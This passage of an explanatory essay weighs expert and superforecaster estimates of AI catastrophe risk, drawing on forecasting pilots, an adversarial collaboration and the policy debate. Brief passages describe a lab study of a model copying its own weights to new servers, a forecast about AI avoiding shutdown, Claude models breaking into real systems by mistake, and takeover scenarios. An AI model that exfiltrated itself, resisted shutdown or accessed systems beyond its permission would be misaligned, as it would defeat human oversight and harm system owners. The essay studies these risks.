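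Cooke's method assumes that people who do well on the test questions will also do well on the question that matters. This is plausible for volcanoes, because organisers can base test questions on past eruptions, and scientists have used the method to advise the authorities on the island of Montserrat. No AI takeover has happened, so organisers have no past cases to base questions on. They could ask about AI test scores instead, but in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no relation to their views on the risks by 2100. Weighting people by their answers to such questions would make the combined estimate look more scientific without making it more reliable.

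In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The pilot compared the participants' forecasts with their accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions. Such questions can show that someone is overconfident, but not whether she understands AI.

The pilot was more useful for showing where the two groups disagreed. The experts gave a median 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, while the superforecasters gave 8%. When the organisers told both groups to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. But the groups still disagreed about the chance of extreme effects on society, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' medians for these events were all above 18%, and the superforecasters'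 were all below 0.5%. Even assuming a tenfold acceleration didn't close the gap. The sample of eighteen people was very small, but the result suggests that testing AI on month-long projects would settle much of the disagreement about speed and little of it about danger.

### Bringing opponents together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree do research together to find out why. The journal article *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 people over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The concerned group had eleven specialists, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two specialists.

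The Forecasting Research Institute asked a concerned group and a sceptical group how likely an existential catastrophe was by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median ended at 20% and the sceptics' at 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI risk had started to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 came out.

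Learning the answer to the best near-term question they found, whether METR or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, would on average close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. One reason is that people shouldn't expect future evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average, because if they did, they should change it now. The institute gives the example of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a reassuring event is 20% likely. Her estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't, so her expected estimate is still 25% (0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7).

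The two sides also cared about different evidence. Progress in alignment research mattered most to the concerned group, while the sceptics wanted to know whether AI would seek power in harmful ways or help create lethal technologies. Near-term economic effects mattered little to either group. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, whereas the concerned group thought about the large animals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many steps and preferred demonstrations.

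This is more useful to a government than the average of the two medians, about 10%, which represents neither group. The government could pay for the demonstrations that sceptics say would persuade them, but both sides would have to agree beforehand on what counts. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model copied to new servers what it had been led to treat as its own code and weights. They also report that models can't reliably complete key steps of copying themselves in the real world, such as passing identity checks. Without prior agreement, each side could say this evidence supports its view.

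### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't rely on such estimates at all. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Neither method works for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to use personal judgement. They think that putting a number on this judgement makes it look better founded than it is. They add that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they can accept, and that a forecaster's hunch doesn't meet this standard.

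A good track record doesn't help much with very rare events. Suppose there are 100 unrelated dangers, each with a true chance of 1 in 10,000. One forecaster gives the right figure for all of them and another says 1% for each. Most likely, none of the disasters will happen. The first forecaster gave that result a probability of 99% and the second 37%, so the result favours the first by a factor of only 2.7, although their estimates for each danger are 100 times apart.

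The usual reply is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that debates about AI policy already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but that people rarely state the figure they assume. If an official believes a disaster would be 99 times as bad as success would be good, and she releases a model, she is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 1%. If she states a number, others can at least challenge it.

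The reply is right, but many decisions don't require a precise number. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units. Safety tests cost 1 unit and reduce its probability by a tenth, so they are worth having if the probability without them is above 0.1%. A pause in development costs 200 units and halves the probability, so the threshold for a pause is 4%. With these made-up numbers, both groups' median estimates in the adversarial collaboration would justify the tests (the sceptics' only just), but only the concerned group's would justify the pause.

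A government could therefore introduce the tests without deciding which group was right. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. But a government considering the pause has to judge whether the risk is above 4%, even if it never states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a good reason not to treat 20% as a measurement, but a weaker reason to ignore the range of estimates, because the range shows which policies depend on who is right.

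### Is disagreement itself alarming?

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the lack of consensus is bad news, because experts in a mature field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. Immature fields are usually safe, since nobody could build a nuclear bomb without understanding how it works. But companies train AI systems without knowing much about how they work inside, so the systems can become powerful while the science is still immature. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physicists arguing about basic principles while setting off ever larger explosions. They admit that disagreement doesn't prove that superintelligence would kill everyone, which is their larger thesis, and they advise readers to judge the arguments themselves.

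Yudkowsky and Soares are right that disagreement among experts is no reason to relax. If engineers were divided over whether a bridge would hold, few people would drive across it. But whether disagreement should make someone more worried depends on what they expected. Someone who thought specialists agreed that AI was safe should worry more, while someone who thought they agreed it was deadly should worry slightly less. If specialists don't understand these systems, confident predictions of disaster also become less credible, including the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

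Much of the disagreement concerns more than how AI works. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its two groups differed over how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond. Kapoor and colleagues likewise disagree with Christiano largely about human institutions. A complete science of neural networks might settle how often AI would develop dangerous goals, but probably not how well society would respond.

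People have also built powerful machines before understanding them and avoided catastrophe. Engineers ran steam engines for more than a century before physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics. Boilers exploded and killed many people, but engineers studied the wreckage and built safer ones. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that nobody would be left to study an AI takeover. Their argument is therefore strongest if the first serious failure leaves no survivors. Smaller failures can come first, as the four times Claude models broke into real systems by mistake show, but companies may not learn enough from them in time.
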